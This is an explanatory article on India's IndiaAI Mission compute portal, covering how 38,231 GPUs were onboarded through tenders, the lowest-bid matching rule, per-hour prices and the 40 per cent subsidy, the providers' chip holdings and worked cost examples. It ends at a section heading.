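# The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs: India's subsidised computing for AI

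## What did the minister announce in March 2026?

The IndiaAI Mission is an Indian government programme that supports research and business in artificial intelligence (AI). Its largest part subsidises computing power. Private cloud companies offer their AI chips through a government website, the compute portal. Approved Indian users rent the chips by the hour, and the government pays part of the bill. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the programme through a division called IndiaAI.

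On 25 March 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, reported on the mission in a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The mission had added more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) to the portal and approved 190 projects, according to the state broadcaster's report that evening, News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). The ministry's own summary, Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* (2026), gives the count as "more than 38 thousand" and the price only as "an affordable rate". The news agency IANS gave the more precise figures that most later coverage repeats, 38,231 GPUs at around ₹65 per GPU per hour.

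Prasada added that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", which he did not name. He most likely meant Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The same statement, which TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* reported at greater length, also covered India's attempts to make its own chips. These include processor projects based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, and a factory that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat for ₹91,526 crore. The factory will make chips with features of 28 to 110 nanometres, several generations behind what a current AI GPU needs, so for now the portal depends on imports.

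### GPUs, GPU-hours and crores

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers developed it to draw images, which means repeating the same simple arithmetic for millions of points on a screen, and the neural networks behind modern AI need similar arithmetic. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, a budget study for the New Delhi institute PRS Legislative Research, calls GPUs crucial for both training and deploying AI models. The mission uses the word loosely. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists the sources of its suppliers' chips as Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and Google. The AI chips that Amazon and Google design are accelerators, which do AI arithmetic and little else, and are not GPUs in the strict sense.

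Training, which means building a model from data, takes an enormous amount of computation all at once. *Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024), an analysis for the think tank Carnegie India, puts the figure for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, so training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common recent training GPU, sustains perhaps 0.4 petaflops in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would take 9,100 days, or 25 years, to train GPT-3, and a thousand working together would take nine days. GPT-3 is small compared with the models of 2026. The thousand GPUs would also have to be close together, with fast links between them, which is one reason why 38,000 GPUs spread over more than a dozen companies do not amount to one very large computer.

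Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes little computing power, but the total grows with every request and so with the number of users. MeitY official Abhishek Singh estimated in Convergence Now's *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh* that India would need at least 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs if 100 to 200 million people took up AI services. Training the country's first models had required far fewer.

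The scheme prices and grants computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU rented for one hour. Eight GPUs running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours, which cost ₹5,200 at ₹65 each. Prices on the portal vary widely by chip type. The GPT-3 example above comes to about 218,000 GPU-hours on H100s.

An Indian official would write that last number as 2.18 lakh. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, and Indian budgets use crores of rupees. The mission's full outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore is ₹103.7 billion, which Mohanty converted to $1.3 billion at the 2024 exchange rate. By that conversion, one crore is about $125,000 and the ₹65 rate is about 80 US cents.

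### The mission and its seven pillars

The Union Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved the mission on 7 March 2024. The government's press office announced that evening that the money would cover five years (PIB, *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission*, 2024). The outlay caps what the government may spend over that period, and each year's budget releases part of it.

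The Cabinet divided the mission into seven components, which officials call pillars. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a December answer to the upper house of parliament, lists the sum for each.

| Pillar | Outlay (₹ crore) | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | Access to GPUs |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Indian foundation models |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Capital for AI start-ups |
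| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | Fellowships, courses and teaching labs |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% | AI tools for public problems such as crop and health services |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | Public-sector data in a form AI developers can use |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% | Administration and reserve |
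| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% | |

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Building one takes a lot of GPU time, so the top two lines of the table belong together, and they account for 63 per cent of the money. The mission sets aside a fifth as much for Safe & Trusted AI as for overheads.

Prasada's reply in March 2026 covered most of the mission's pillars. IANS reported that 12 organisations and consortia were developing foundation models with the mission's support, that the mission had selected 30 applications in fields such as farming and health care, and that 13 responsible AI projects were under way, up from eight in December 2024. The government was also supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and had opened 27 AI labs in smaller cities. Headlines focused on the GPU count, and most of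 the argument over how the mission divides its money has also been about the compute pillar.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, an opinion piece for the newspaper The Pioneer, Sahdev (2026) compares computing power to a stove and data to the ingredients. Sahdev argues that chips get cheaper every year without India's help and that a GPU is close to scrap after about eight years. In Sahdev's view, India's real advantage is its languages, 22 of them recognised in the constitution and hundreds more not, yet the Datasets Platform receives less than a twentieth of the compute outlay. Sahdev writes that the mission "has bought a great many stoves", but the cloud companies own the chips and bear the loss as they age. The point about price is harder to dismiss. Since chips are getting cheaper anyway, the subsidy mostly gives Indian teams earlier access to computing power, and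 whether that is worth the money depends on what they do with it while the subsidy lasts.

The compute pillar began with a much smaller figure than 38,000 GPUs. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* promised infrastructure of "10,000 or more" GPUs, which the state would build in partnership with private companies, and a marketplace where developers could find ready-trained models.

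In 2024, people disagreed about that target. Mohanty, summarising meetings with officials, executives, founders and academics, called it conservative even compared with single companies' computing, since Meta alone expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by 2025. Many technologists thought India's existing public supercomputers were far too weak for its AI ambitions. Others doubted that there was enough demand. Most Indian start-ups seemed to be running models rather than training them, which takes less computing, and some people suspected that the public supercomputers were already partly idle. Nobody could settle the question because India had no reliable data on how much of its computing was in use. Mohanty advised India to look beyond total capacity and first decide what it wanted the computing for.

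On paper, the mission has almost four times the 10,000 GPUs it aimed for, within the original outlay. The compute pillar's ₹4,563 crore would have provided about ₹46 lakh, or $57,000, for each of 10,000 GPUs, which might well have been enough to buy and house them. With 38,231 GPUs, the same budget comes to ₹12 lakh each, or about $15,000, well below the purchase price of an H100. The government could not have bought that many chips of that class with this money. Because it rents them, it can count every chip that a cloud company is willing to offer and pay only for the hours that approved users take up.

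### Onboarded, installed, assigned, used

A GPU is "onboarded" once an empanelled provider, a cloud company that qualified through the government's tender, commits it to the scheme. The state has not bought the GPU, and it may still be on order. It is "installed" once it is running in a data centre, "assigned" once the mission has allotted it to a user, and "used" while that user is running work on it.

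In February 2025, after the opening tender, MeitY told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs and that 14,461 of them, or 77 per cent, were already installed. Those chips were in the bidders' own data centres before the scheme had any users, so adding them to the portal widened access without increasing the number of GPUs in India. By June 2025 the companies had offered 34,333 GPUs and installed about 17,300, according to an Economic Times report cited in Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Offers had nearly doubled in four months while the number installed rose by a fifth, so the installed share fell to half.

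The gap later widened again, according to an Economic Times report cited by the website veda.ng. The report, based on a letter from IndiaAI to the providers, said users were running 7,418 of the 33,099 GPUs committed. MeitY has not published that series, so the figures depend on the newspaper's account of the letter.

### The GPU count and the project count

The 38,231 in Prasada's reply is a count of onboarded GPUs, and it had hardly changed in five months. A government explainer from PIB gave 38,000 in October 2025, and PIB repeated that figure in February 2026 along with the ₹65 rate. The count could not show whether providers were plugging in more machines or users were running more work on them, since neither changes the number of chips on offer.

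Reports have also used the 38,000 figure to describe different things. In December 2025 IANS ran the headline *Over Rs 10,300 crore allocated for IndiaAI Mission, 38,000 GPUs deployed*, though "deployed" suggests the machines were already in use. Outlook Business wrote of a proposal to "purchase" the GPUs of the early tender rounds. Menon equates the 38,000 with India's "national compute capacity", which leaves out every GPU that Indian companies and universities run outside the scheme. Singh said India currently has around 62,000 GPUs. He was presumably counting some chips from outside the mission, or some still to arrive, and his total is not a substitute for the number on the portal.

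IANS described the 190 projects as approved "under the mission", which could include anything from a student fellowship to a chatbot. By August 2026 the number had risen to 237, and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) described them more specifically as projects approved for subsidised computing. Approval lets a team use GPU time at the lower price, but it doesn't show that the team has started work.

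The projects also vary in size. Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 and students ran five, and each counts as one project whether it needs a single GPU for a week or hundreds for months. The August statement included a better measure, the 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours sanctioned. That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours for each of the 237 projects, equivalent to eight GPUs running continuously for nearly seven months.

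## What does it mean that a GPU has been "onboarded"?

A company gets its GPUs onto the compute portal through a tender. It must pass a technical check, offer at least 1,000 chips and accept the lowest price any bidder quoted for each type. It then has six months to install the machines. The government adds the GPUs to its total once the company accepts the price, so the total can include chips up to six months before they are installed.

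### The tender, step by step

IndiaAI opened the process on 16 August 2024 with a "request for empanelment", which carried no promise of orders. IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024) called for computing, storage, networking and software that users would reach over the internet, and bidders did not have to hand over any hardware.

*Government invites bids to empanel AI infrastructure providers*, a PTI report published by Upstox, describes the main conditions for bidders. Each had to make 1,000 "AI compute units" available within six months of signing an agreement, and each unit had to manage at least 15 teraflops (15 trillion calculations per second). The speed requirement was easy to meet, since an H100 sustains roughly 25 times as much. Accelerators from Google and Amazon also qualified.

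The thousand-unit minimum was much harder to meet. A thousand H100s cost about $30 million at the time, more than most Indian cloud start-ups could spend on a customer who promised no orders. The government relaxed some eligibility criteria so that smaller companies could take part, according to Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. Even so, half of the 14 providers on the mission's list offer between 1,000 and 1,080 units, at or just above the minimum.

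IndiaAI reported that more than 50 companies attended a meeting for prospective bidders in late August. Their questions led to four rounds of corrections to the tender, and the deadline was extended from 6 September to 28 November. Nineteen companies submitted bids.

Each bid had a technical part and a financial part, and officials opened the financial part only if the bidder had passed the technical one. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) reports that 13 of the 19 bidders met the basic criteria and presented their plans to a technical committee, which passed ten. Officials opened those ten bidders' prices on 22 January 2025. Three of the nine companies that were eliminated, Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech and Sify, qualified at the next attempt. Ishan and Sify are now among the four largest suppliers on the portal.

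Empanelment lasts 36 months, and the two sides can agree to extend it by 12. For the first ten companies, it ends in early 2028, or in early 2029 if extended, about when the five-year mission ends.

### Matching the lowest price

Bidders quoted separate prices for different configurations and rental periods. MeitY's January 2025 release lists 30 configurations, from a single chip to a server with 16, with hourly rates for on-demand use and for reservations of one, six and twelve months. The lowest bid in each category became the L1 price. The company that made that bid joined the panel first, and every other bidder with the same type of chip could join by agreeing to charge no more than the L1 price.

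For example, the SXM version of the H100 goes into servers where eight GPUs share very fast links. E2E Networks, a cloud company, made the lowest bid for it, ₹170 an hour. Any other bidder that wanted to offer that chip had to match that price.

The matching rule let the government get both a low price and many GPUs. In a conventional tender the cheapest bidder wins, but E2E had only about 700 H100s. Yotta Data Services, part of the property and data-centre group Hiranandani, had 8,192. Yotta was not the lowest bidder in any GPU category in January 2025. It qualified only by matching other companies' prices, and it accounted for about half of the GPUs.

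The lowest bidder (L1) for a GPU model keeps an advantage even when other companies match its price. *India's AI Ambitions Gain Traction as MeitY Awards Tender* (Kumar, 2025), citing the Economic Times, reports that when a user requests GPUs of one model, the L1 bidder has the first claim on the job, and the next lowest bidder is called only if the L1 bidder cannot supply them all. A company that only matches the L1 price may therefore wait a long time for small jobs. Large training jobs go to whichever company has enough chips, which has favoured Yotta.

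The tender also allowed IndiaAI to reopen the bidding every quarter. In MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a March answer to the upper house, the ministry said it had invited the next proposals on 21 February from new and existing providers. They could offer the existing L1 price or a lower one, so the L1 price for a given chip cannot rise under these rules.

The price fell quickly at first. In May 2025 Cyfuture undercut E2E's H100 price by exactly 10 per cent, to ₹153, and the portal still listed that rate in March 2026. In a later round Vensysco, another provider, lowered its prices without adding any GPUs. *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight* (Aryan, 2025) quotes officials as saying that after three rounds they would move to continuous empanelment, which would let any company join if it matched the lowest price.

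### Who pays for an idle GPU?

The government had reasons to rent besides cost and uncertain demand. A state-owned facility would have needed buildings, power and imported chips before anyone could use it, whereas several bidders already had machines running. The government also needed to address the high price of renting GPUs in India, which was about twice that in countries with large numbers of them, according to an estimate reported by PTI.

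Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, praised the arrangement in a company statement (Yotta, 2025). He said the government had left the investment risk to service providers and given its money to the people who needed computing, instead of building data centres and buying chips itself. Yotta had an obvious interest in praising the scheme, but the tender terms support his description. According to PTI, the tender document stated that it was not an offer to enter into a procurement agreement. IndiaAI would pay only for services that approved projects had used, and only up to the approved subsidy.

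An idle GPU therefore earns its owner nothing from the mission, while the owner still pays for the loan, the building and the staff. The size of the loss depends on the kind of company. Yotta and E2E run their own chips. Others resell capacity from foreign clouds, as Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* explained in its coverage of the second round. CMS Computers, Locuz, Orient and Vensysco partner with Amazon's AWS, and Ishan and Sify appear on the mission's list with Google Cloud. An idle hour probably costs these resellers less, since AWS and Google can rent the same chips to other customers. If these six companies get all their chips from AWS and Google, resold capacity makes up about 40 per cent of the GPUs on the mission's latest list.

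The risk turned out to be real for companies with their own machines. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." In its newest bidding round, the government has agreed to take on part of the risk by buying five years of GPU time in advance.

### From 18,693 to 38,231

The published totals look inconsistent because they count GPUs at different points in the tender. One of them even went down.

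| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | 18,693 | GPUs in the ten qualified bids, before anyone had matched prices |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | GPUs from those bids that companies had agreed to supply at L1 prices |
| May 2025 | 18,417 | GPUs on the panel just before the second round's results |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | The same, plus 15,916 from the second round |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | The same, plus 48 |
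| March 2026 | 38,231 | The same, plus 3,850 from the third round |
| Undated, probably later in 2026 | 45,081 | The mission's list of providers |

The total fell from 18,693 GPUs to 14,517 because companies had to match the lowest bids and some refused. MeitY published those bids on 30 January 2025, and companies had until 14 February to accept them, according to Hindustan Times' *10 FIRMS SET TO PROVIDE 14K GPUS*. CIO Insider's *IndiaAI Mission to Install 14,000 GPUs for Compute Capacity* (2025) reported that the AWS partners would not match the lowest bid on 2,400 H100s. They had good reason to hesitate, because E2E's ₹170 bid was about a third of the market price in MeitY's comparison.

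By the end of May the first-round figure had risen back to 18,417, and the ministry didn't explain why. The companies that had refused in February most likely changed their minds. CMS and Orient, both AWS partners, took no part in the second round and added nothing in the third, yet each now has 700 H100s on the mission's list. Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, also seems to have increased its offer, from the 312 chips CIO Insider reported in February to the 1,000 now on the list. The 18,417 figure is a count of GPUs on the panel, whereas the original 18,693 was a count of bids, though some people treat them as two versions of one number because they are so close.

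The second round nearly doubled the total. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced 15,916 more GPUs from seven companies, four of them new to the panel. Yotta offered just over half of these, 8,192 Nvidia B200s. The B200 is newer and faster than the H100, and no one had offered it in the first round.

In July 2025 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told parliament that 14 providers had onboarded 34,381 GPUs (Lokmat Times, 2025). The additional 48 probably came from Cyfuture, whose commitment has risen from 1,184 GPUs in June to 1,232 now.

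The third round included Google's chips. Telecomlive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster* includes a breakdown that Abhishek Singh, then the mission's chief executive, gave the Economic Times. Locuz added 1,300 H100s. Sify added 800 H200s, 700 of Nvidia's small L4 chips and 1,000 of Google's Trillium, the sixth generation of its tensor processing unit (TPU). Ishan added 50 more Trilliums. The round therefore added 3,850 chips, including 1,050 TPUs. Adding 3,850 to 34,381 gives exactly 38,231. Another figure in circulation, 38,183, omits Cyfuture's 48.

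At the end of May 2025, officials told Aryan that India would have about 46,000 GPUs by 10 June. To reach that total, the third round would have had to bring in nearly 12,000. It brought in a third of that, and no new companies.

The list of providers on IndiaAI's compute portal does come close to 46,000, with a total of 45,081. It is undated but presumably more recent than the March 2026 figure, since its total is higher. Two companies account for nearly all of the 6,850 additional chips. Ishan raised its number of Trilliums from 50 to 4,548, and E2E added 2,048 H200s. Two-thirds of the growth since the third round has thus been in Trilliums, accelerators that Google designs and runs in its own cloud.

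### Which companies offer which chips?

All these totals count every chip as one, although the chips differ widely. In March 2026 a B200 cost about seven times as much per hour as an L4. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026), a guide for applicants, suggests uses for most types. It recommends servers with eight H100 SXMs or eight MI300Xs, AMD's comparable chip, for training foundation models of 70 to 100 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns from data). It recommends the L4 for jobs such as detecting signatures and running small language models, and the L40S, a somewhat larger Nvidia chip, for verifying faces and running medium-sized language models.

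The table below divides the mission's list along those lines. The middle column has the chips that companies use to train large models: Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, AMD's MI300X and MI325X, and Google's Trillium. The next column has chips better suited to inference or smaller training jobs. These include the A100 (Nvidia's main training chip before the H100), Intel's Gaudi, and Amazon's Inferentia 2 and Trainium 1. Amazon designed Trainium for training, but Trainium 1 is the first generation.

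| Provider | Suited to training large models | Mainly inference and smaller jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 8,192 H100, 8,192 B200 | 1,024 L40S | 17,408 |
| Ishan Infotech | 4,548 Trillium, 400 H200, 304 H100 | 300 L4 | 5,552 |
| Locuz | 2,100 H200, 2,000 H100 | 200 Inferentia 2, 100 Trainium 1 | 4,400 |
| Sify | 1,200 H200, 1,000 Trillium, 304 H100 | 1,000 L4 | 3,504 |
| E2E Networks | 2,304 H200, 716 H100 | 176 A100, 104 L4, 101 L40S | 3,401 |
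| Vensysco | 2,000 H100 | 200 Inferentia 2, 100 A100, 100 Trainium 1 | 2,400 |
| Cyfuture | 168 H100, 160 MI300X, 144 MI325X | 400 A100, 120 L40S, 120 Gaudi 2, 120 Gaudi 3 | 1,232 |
| NxtGen | 512 H200, 512 MI325X, 40 H100 | 8 L40S, 8 Gaudi 2 | 1,080 |
| Tata Communications | 448 H200, 256 H100 | 256 L40S, 100 L4 | 1,060 |
| Netmagic | 496 H100, 200 H200, 32 MI300X | 208 L40S, 104 L4 | 1,040 |
| CtrlS | 620 H100, 128 MI300X | 256 L40S | 1,004 |
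| CMS Computers | 700 H100 | 200 Inferentia 2, 100 Trainium 1 | 1,000 |
| Jio Platforms | 752 H200, 248 MI300X | none | 1,000 |
| Orient Technologies | 700 H100 | 200 Inferentia 2, 100 Trainium 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 39,376 | 5,705 | 45,081 |

The government's August 2026 statement, in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, reported 15 providers, one more than the list includes. Business Standard still gave the number as 14 in October.

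About 87 per cent of the chips are of types that can train large models. Such chips were already the majority in the first-round bids, where 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s made up 77 per cent of the 18,693 GPUs, according to Business Standard. These chips also handle inference well, and IndiaAI's guide suggests them for it, so teams that only want to run a model can use them too, though they may rent a more powerful chip than they need.

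However, the 87 per cent overstates how much large-scale training the portal could support. The list puts all versions of the H100 in one column, though some are better for training than others. The PCIe version fits an ordinary server slot and usually has slower links to other GPUs, and the guide recommends it for clusters that run small models. Many holdings are also too small for big jobs. NxtGen has 40 H100s and Netmagic has 32 MI300Xs, which is enough to adapt an existing model but hardly enough to build a large one from scratch. Only Yotta and Ishan offer more than 4,000 of any one chip, and Ishan's are TPUs, which need different software from Nvidia's GPUs.

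Yotta's position is therefore stronger than its share of the count suggests. The company had more than half of the GPUs after the second round, 46 per cent of the 38,231 in March 2026, and 39 per cent of the 45,081. No other provider on the list has nearly as many Nvidia chips, which most Indian teams write their software for. If Yotta is late or runs into trouble, no other provider in the mission could take over a training run on several thousand Nvidia GPUs.

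### What had the companies installed?

MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) put the number of installed GPUs at 14,461. Eleven days later, CIO Insider reported that a little over 10,000 of about 14,000 were available, and that companies such as Jio and CtrlS had yet to buy the rest. Both figures could be right. About 4,200 GPUs dropped out between the two reports, and if most of those were already running in AWS's cloud, the installed number would have fallen by about that much.

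The later total of about 17,300 dates from a review that Singh held with the providers on 16 June 2025. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* gives some of the detail by company:

- E2E had made all of its roughly 1,250 GPUs available.
- NxtGen had installed 51 per cent and expected to finish by the end of the month.
- Yotta had installed half of its commitment.
- Cyfuture, which had only just joined, had 80 of its 1,184 running and expected to buy and install the others within three or four months.
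- Jio and CtrlS had installed none. Jio was still buying its chips, and CtrlS could show only purchase orders.

Jio and CtrlS were not yet late. According to Outlook Business, they replied that the six months began with a letter of intent dated 7 February, which gave them until 7 August.

"Installed" was also a loose term. Inc42 reported that Yotta had commissioned 1,504 H100s for the start-up Sarvam AI, plus 108 spares, and 200 for Bhashini, the government's translation service, while another 2,592 were still in testing. The total, 4,404, is close to half of the 9,216 GPUs Yotta had committed in the first round, so Yotta's 50 per cent seems to include machines that no user could yet run. Inc42's details cover only a little over a third of the 17,300. Much of the rest may have been capacity in the AWS and Google clouds, which a reseller can "install" by connecting it to the portal.

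The delays follow from how the tender distributes risk. A company may lose a lot of money if it buys a thousand GPUs before it has customers, but it loses very little by waiting for an order, provided it keeps within the six months. An E2E spokesperson complained to Inc42 that other providers had waited for purchase orders, and called E2E "the only provider that made 100% of empanelled GPUs available on day one". E2E was talking about its competitors, but Jio's and CtrlS's progress by June fits the description.

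The newest chips took longest to arrive. Yotta's 8,192 B200s had been part of the official total since May 2025, but late that year Singh was still expecting around 8,000 B200s to arrive in January. These were almost certainly Yotta's, since no other company on the list offers any. So more than a fifth of the 38,000 GPUs the government was advertising that autumn were not yet available for Indian users to rent. The last published total of installed GPUs appears to be the June 2025 figure of 17,300.

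## What does an hour of GPU time cost, and who pays?

The lowest bid, known as L1, sets the price of an hour on a GPU. The government pays up to 40 per cent of that price, and the user pays the rest.

The SXM version of Nvidia's H100 has an L1 price of ₹153 an hour. A 40 per cent subsidy covers ₹61.20 of that, and the user pays the remaining ₹91.80. Rounded up, that is the ₹92 price for an H100 that Vaishnaw gave the Lok Sabha in July 2025, according to IANS.

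Users with access to the portal must still apply for the subsidy. They request it when they submit their project proposal and a draft bill, according to the questions and answers on IndiaAI's compute portal. If IndiaAI approves, the user pays the remainder directly to the cloud company. MeitY promised eligible users support "to the extent of 40%", which is a maximum, so anyone who gets less pays more than the official prices suggest.

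### Where does ₹65 come from?

Ministers have quoted an average of ₹65 per GPU-hour since July 2025. Prasada repeated it in March 2026 as the subsidised rate for start-ups and academia, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). If ₹65 is the price after a full 40 per cent subsidy, the average L1 price must be about ₹108. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a February answer to the upper house, gives a higher average of ₹115.85, or ₹69.50 after the same subsidy.

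Most of the gap arises because the figures date from different times. The ₹115.85 average comes from the first round of bidding. Millennium Post's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal* reported that Vaishnaw gave the subsidised rate as ₹67 at the portal's launch in March 2025, which implies an L1 average of about ₹112. The ₹65 figure came after the second round, in which bidders cut the price of several common chips by 10 per cent. Such cuts would produce roughly the 6 or 7 per cent fall in the average.

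Business Standard complicates this by putting the average after three rounds at nearly ₹115, and the H100 at around ₹140, in October 2026. Both figures are probably out of date. In January 2025, ₹140 was the lowest bid for the H100 NVL, a version of the chip with more memory. If the average were ₹115 today, the government would have to pay more than 43 per cent of it to bring the price down to ₹65, which its rule does not allow.

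It is less clear how the ministry calculated either average. H100s made up 69 per cent of the chips in the first-round bids. At ₹170 an hour, they would bring the average across all 18,693 chips to ₹117 even if the rest were free. Applying the portal's latest on-demand rates to the 45,081 chips on the mission's list, with all the H100s at the SXM price, gives an average of about ₹162, or ₹97 after a full subsidy. At the cheapest twelve-month rates, the subsidised average is still ₹76. The ministry probably gave small chips more weight than their numbers justify, included long-term rates, or did both. A team renting H100s should budget for ₹92 rather than ₹65.

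A chip with a lower hourly price can cost more per calculation. On paper, an H100 does about eight times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's small L4, for 3.4 times the price. The cheaper chips that lower the average price are poor value for training, though they are good value for light work that would leave an H100 half idle.

### Prices by chip

The table gives on-demand L1 prices per GPU-hour. The March 2026 rates come from IndiaAI's guide for applicants, and the earlier ones come from the Press Information Bureau's *Annexure 1*, which lists the first-round bids. The March H100 rate is the price of an eight-GPU machine divided by eight.

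| GPU | January 2025 (₹) | March 2026 (₹) | March 2026 after 40% subsidy (₹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 50.00 | 44.86 | 26.92 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64.00 | 57.60 | 34.56 |
| Nvidia L40S | 75.00 | 67.50 | 40.50 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 151.00 | 135.90 | 81.54 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 140.00 | 84.00 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170.00 | 153.00 | 91.80 |
| AMD MI300X | 210.28 | 168.22 | 100.93 |
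| Nvidia B200 | no bids | 323.00 | 193.80 |

Cyfuture made most of the reductions. In the second round, whose prices MeitY published in May 2025, it cut the lowest bids for the Gaudi 2, L40S and A100 by 10 per cent, the same as for the H100, and the lowest bid for the MI300X by 20 per cent. Those rates had not changed by March 2026. Since then, bidders in the fourth round have cut the B200's price by a tenth to ₹290.70, according to TelecomLive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026), so a user who gets the full subsidy now pays about ₹174.

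In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) described the portal's subsidised rates as under ₹100 an hour. That was true of six of the eight chips in the table. The MI300X cost slightly more than ₹100, and the B200, the most powerful of the eight, cost nearly twice as much.

### Oddities in the price list

Companies bid separately for each size of machine, and nobody adjusts the resulting prices to make them consistent. An eight-chip A100 machine with 40 GB of memory per chip costs ₹3,175.66 an hour, while the version with 80 GB per chip costs ₹1,087.20, about a third as much. In January 2025 the 80 GB machine had cost more, as expected. Locuz made the lowest bid for both, at ₹3,321.95 for the 40 GB machine and ₹4,152.44 for the 80 GB one. Cyfuture then undercut the 80 GB price by 74 per cent, while Vensysco bid only slightly less than Locuz for the 40 GB machine.

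Choosing the 40 GB machine would cost both the user and the government more. With a full subsidy, the government's share alone would be ₹1,270 an hour, more than the whole price of the better machine. IndiaAI's guide suggests both machines for running a language model with 70 billion parameters. It lists their prices side by side but does not warn applicants against choosing the more expensive one.

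H200s cost more per chip in twos and fours than singly or in eights. A single H200 costs ₹140 an hour and an eight-chip machine costs ₹1,125, or about ₹141 per chip, but two- and four-chip machines cost ₹255 per chip. Two single H200s cost ₹280, while a two-chip machine costs ₹510, and a team that needs four chips can have eight for another ₹105. In May 2025 the four-chip machine, at ₹1,360, cost more than the eight-chip one. NxtGen had bid very low for the single chip and the eight-chip machine in the first round of bidding. The two- and four-chip machines were added only in the second round, when the lowest bids, from Netmagic, were much higher.

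NxtGen's bid also made the H200 cheaper than the H100, although the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Most teams that want H100s would do better to ask for H200s, if a provider has them available. Oddly, the PCIe version of the H100 costs more than the SXM version despite its slower links, at ₹2,008 an hour for eight GPUs compared with ₹1,224.

The hourly price per GPU can vary with the number a user takes, even where one company has set the L1 price for every size. Cyfuture did so for the L40S, yet each GPU costs ₹76.50 an hour in a set of four and ₹67.50 alone. Cyfuture had taken 10 per cent off two first-round bids, E2E's for four GPUs and NxtGen's for one, and those bids already differed per GPU. The H100 SXM is among the more consistent cases, at ₹153 per GPU an hour whether a user takes one, two, four or eight.

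### Eight H100s for 30 days

Suppose a start-up wants to adapt an existing language model to Indian legal documents and needs one server with eight H100 SXM GPUs for 30 days. That is 720 hours of server time, or 5,760 GPU-hours. At ₹1,224 an hour for the server, the bill is ₹8.81 lakh. If IndiaAI approves the full subsidy, the government pays ₹3.53 lakh and the start-up pays ₹5.29 lakh.

The start-up could pay less by reserving the server. IndiaAI's *Price Calculator* recommends on-demand pricing for intermittent use and reservations for continuous use, and it lists lower rates for terms of one, six and twelve months. The one-month rate for this server is ₹1,072.80 an hour, which reduces the bill to ₹7.72 lakh, or ₹4.63 lakh after the subsidy. But a reservation covers all 720 hours, whether or not the team has work to run. On-demand rental is cheaper if the team expects to need the server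 for less than about 631 hours, or 88 per cent of the month.

| Eight H100 SXMs for 30 days | Full bill | Government pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | ₹8.81 lakh | ₹3.53 lakh | ₹5.29 lakh |
| One-month reservation | ₹7.72 lakh | ₹3.09 lakh | ₹4.63 lakh |

Storage costs extra. The lowest first-round bid for fast storage was ₹1.20 per gigabyte per month, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Annexure 2*. At that rate, ten terabytes would add ₹12,000, less than 2 per cent of the bill.

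Training a model of GPT-3's size takes about 218,000 H100-hours, which would cost ₹3.3 crore on demand, or ₹2 crore after the subsidy. These figures cover a single successful run, and developers usually spend a good deal more on experiments and failed attempts.

### Is that far below the market price?

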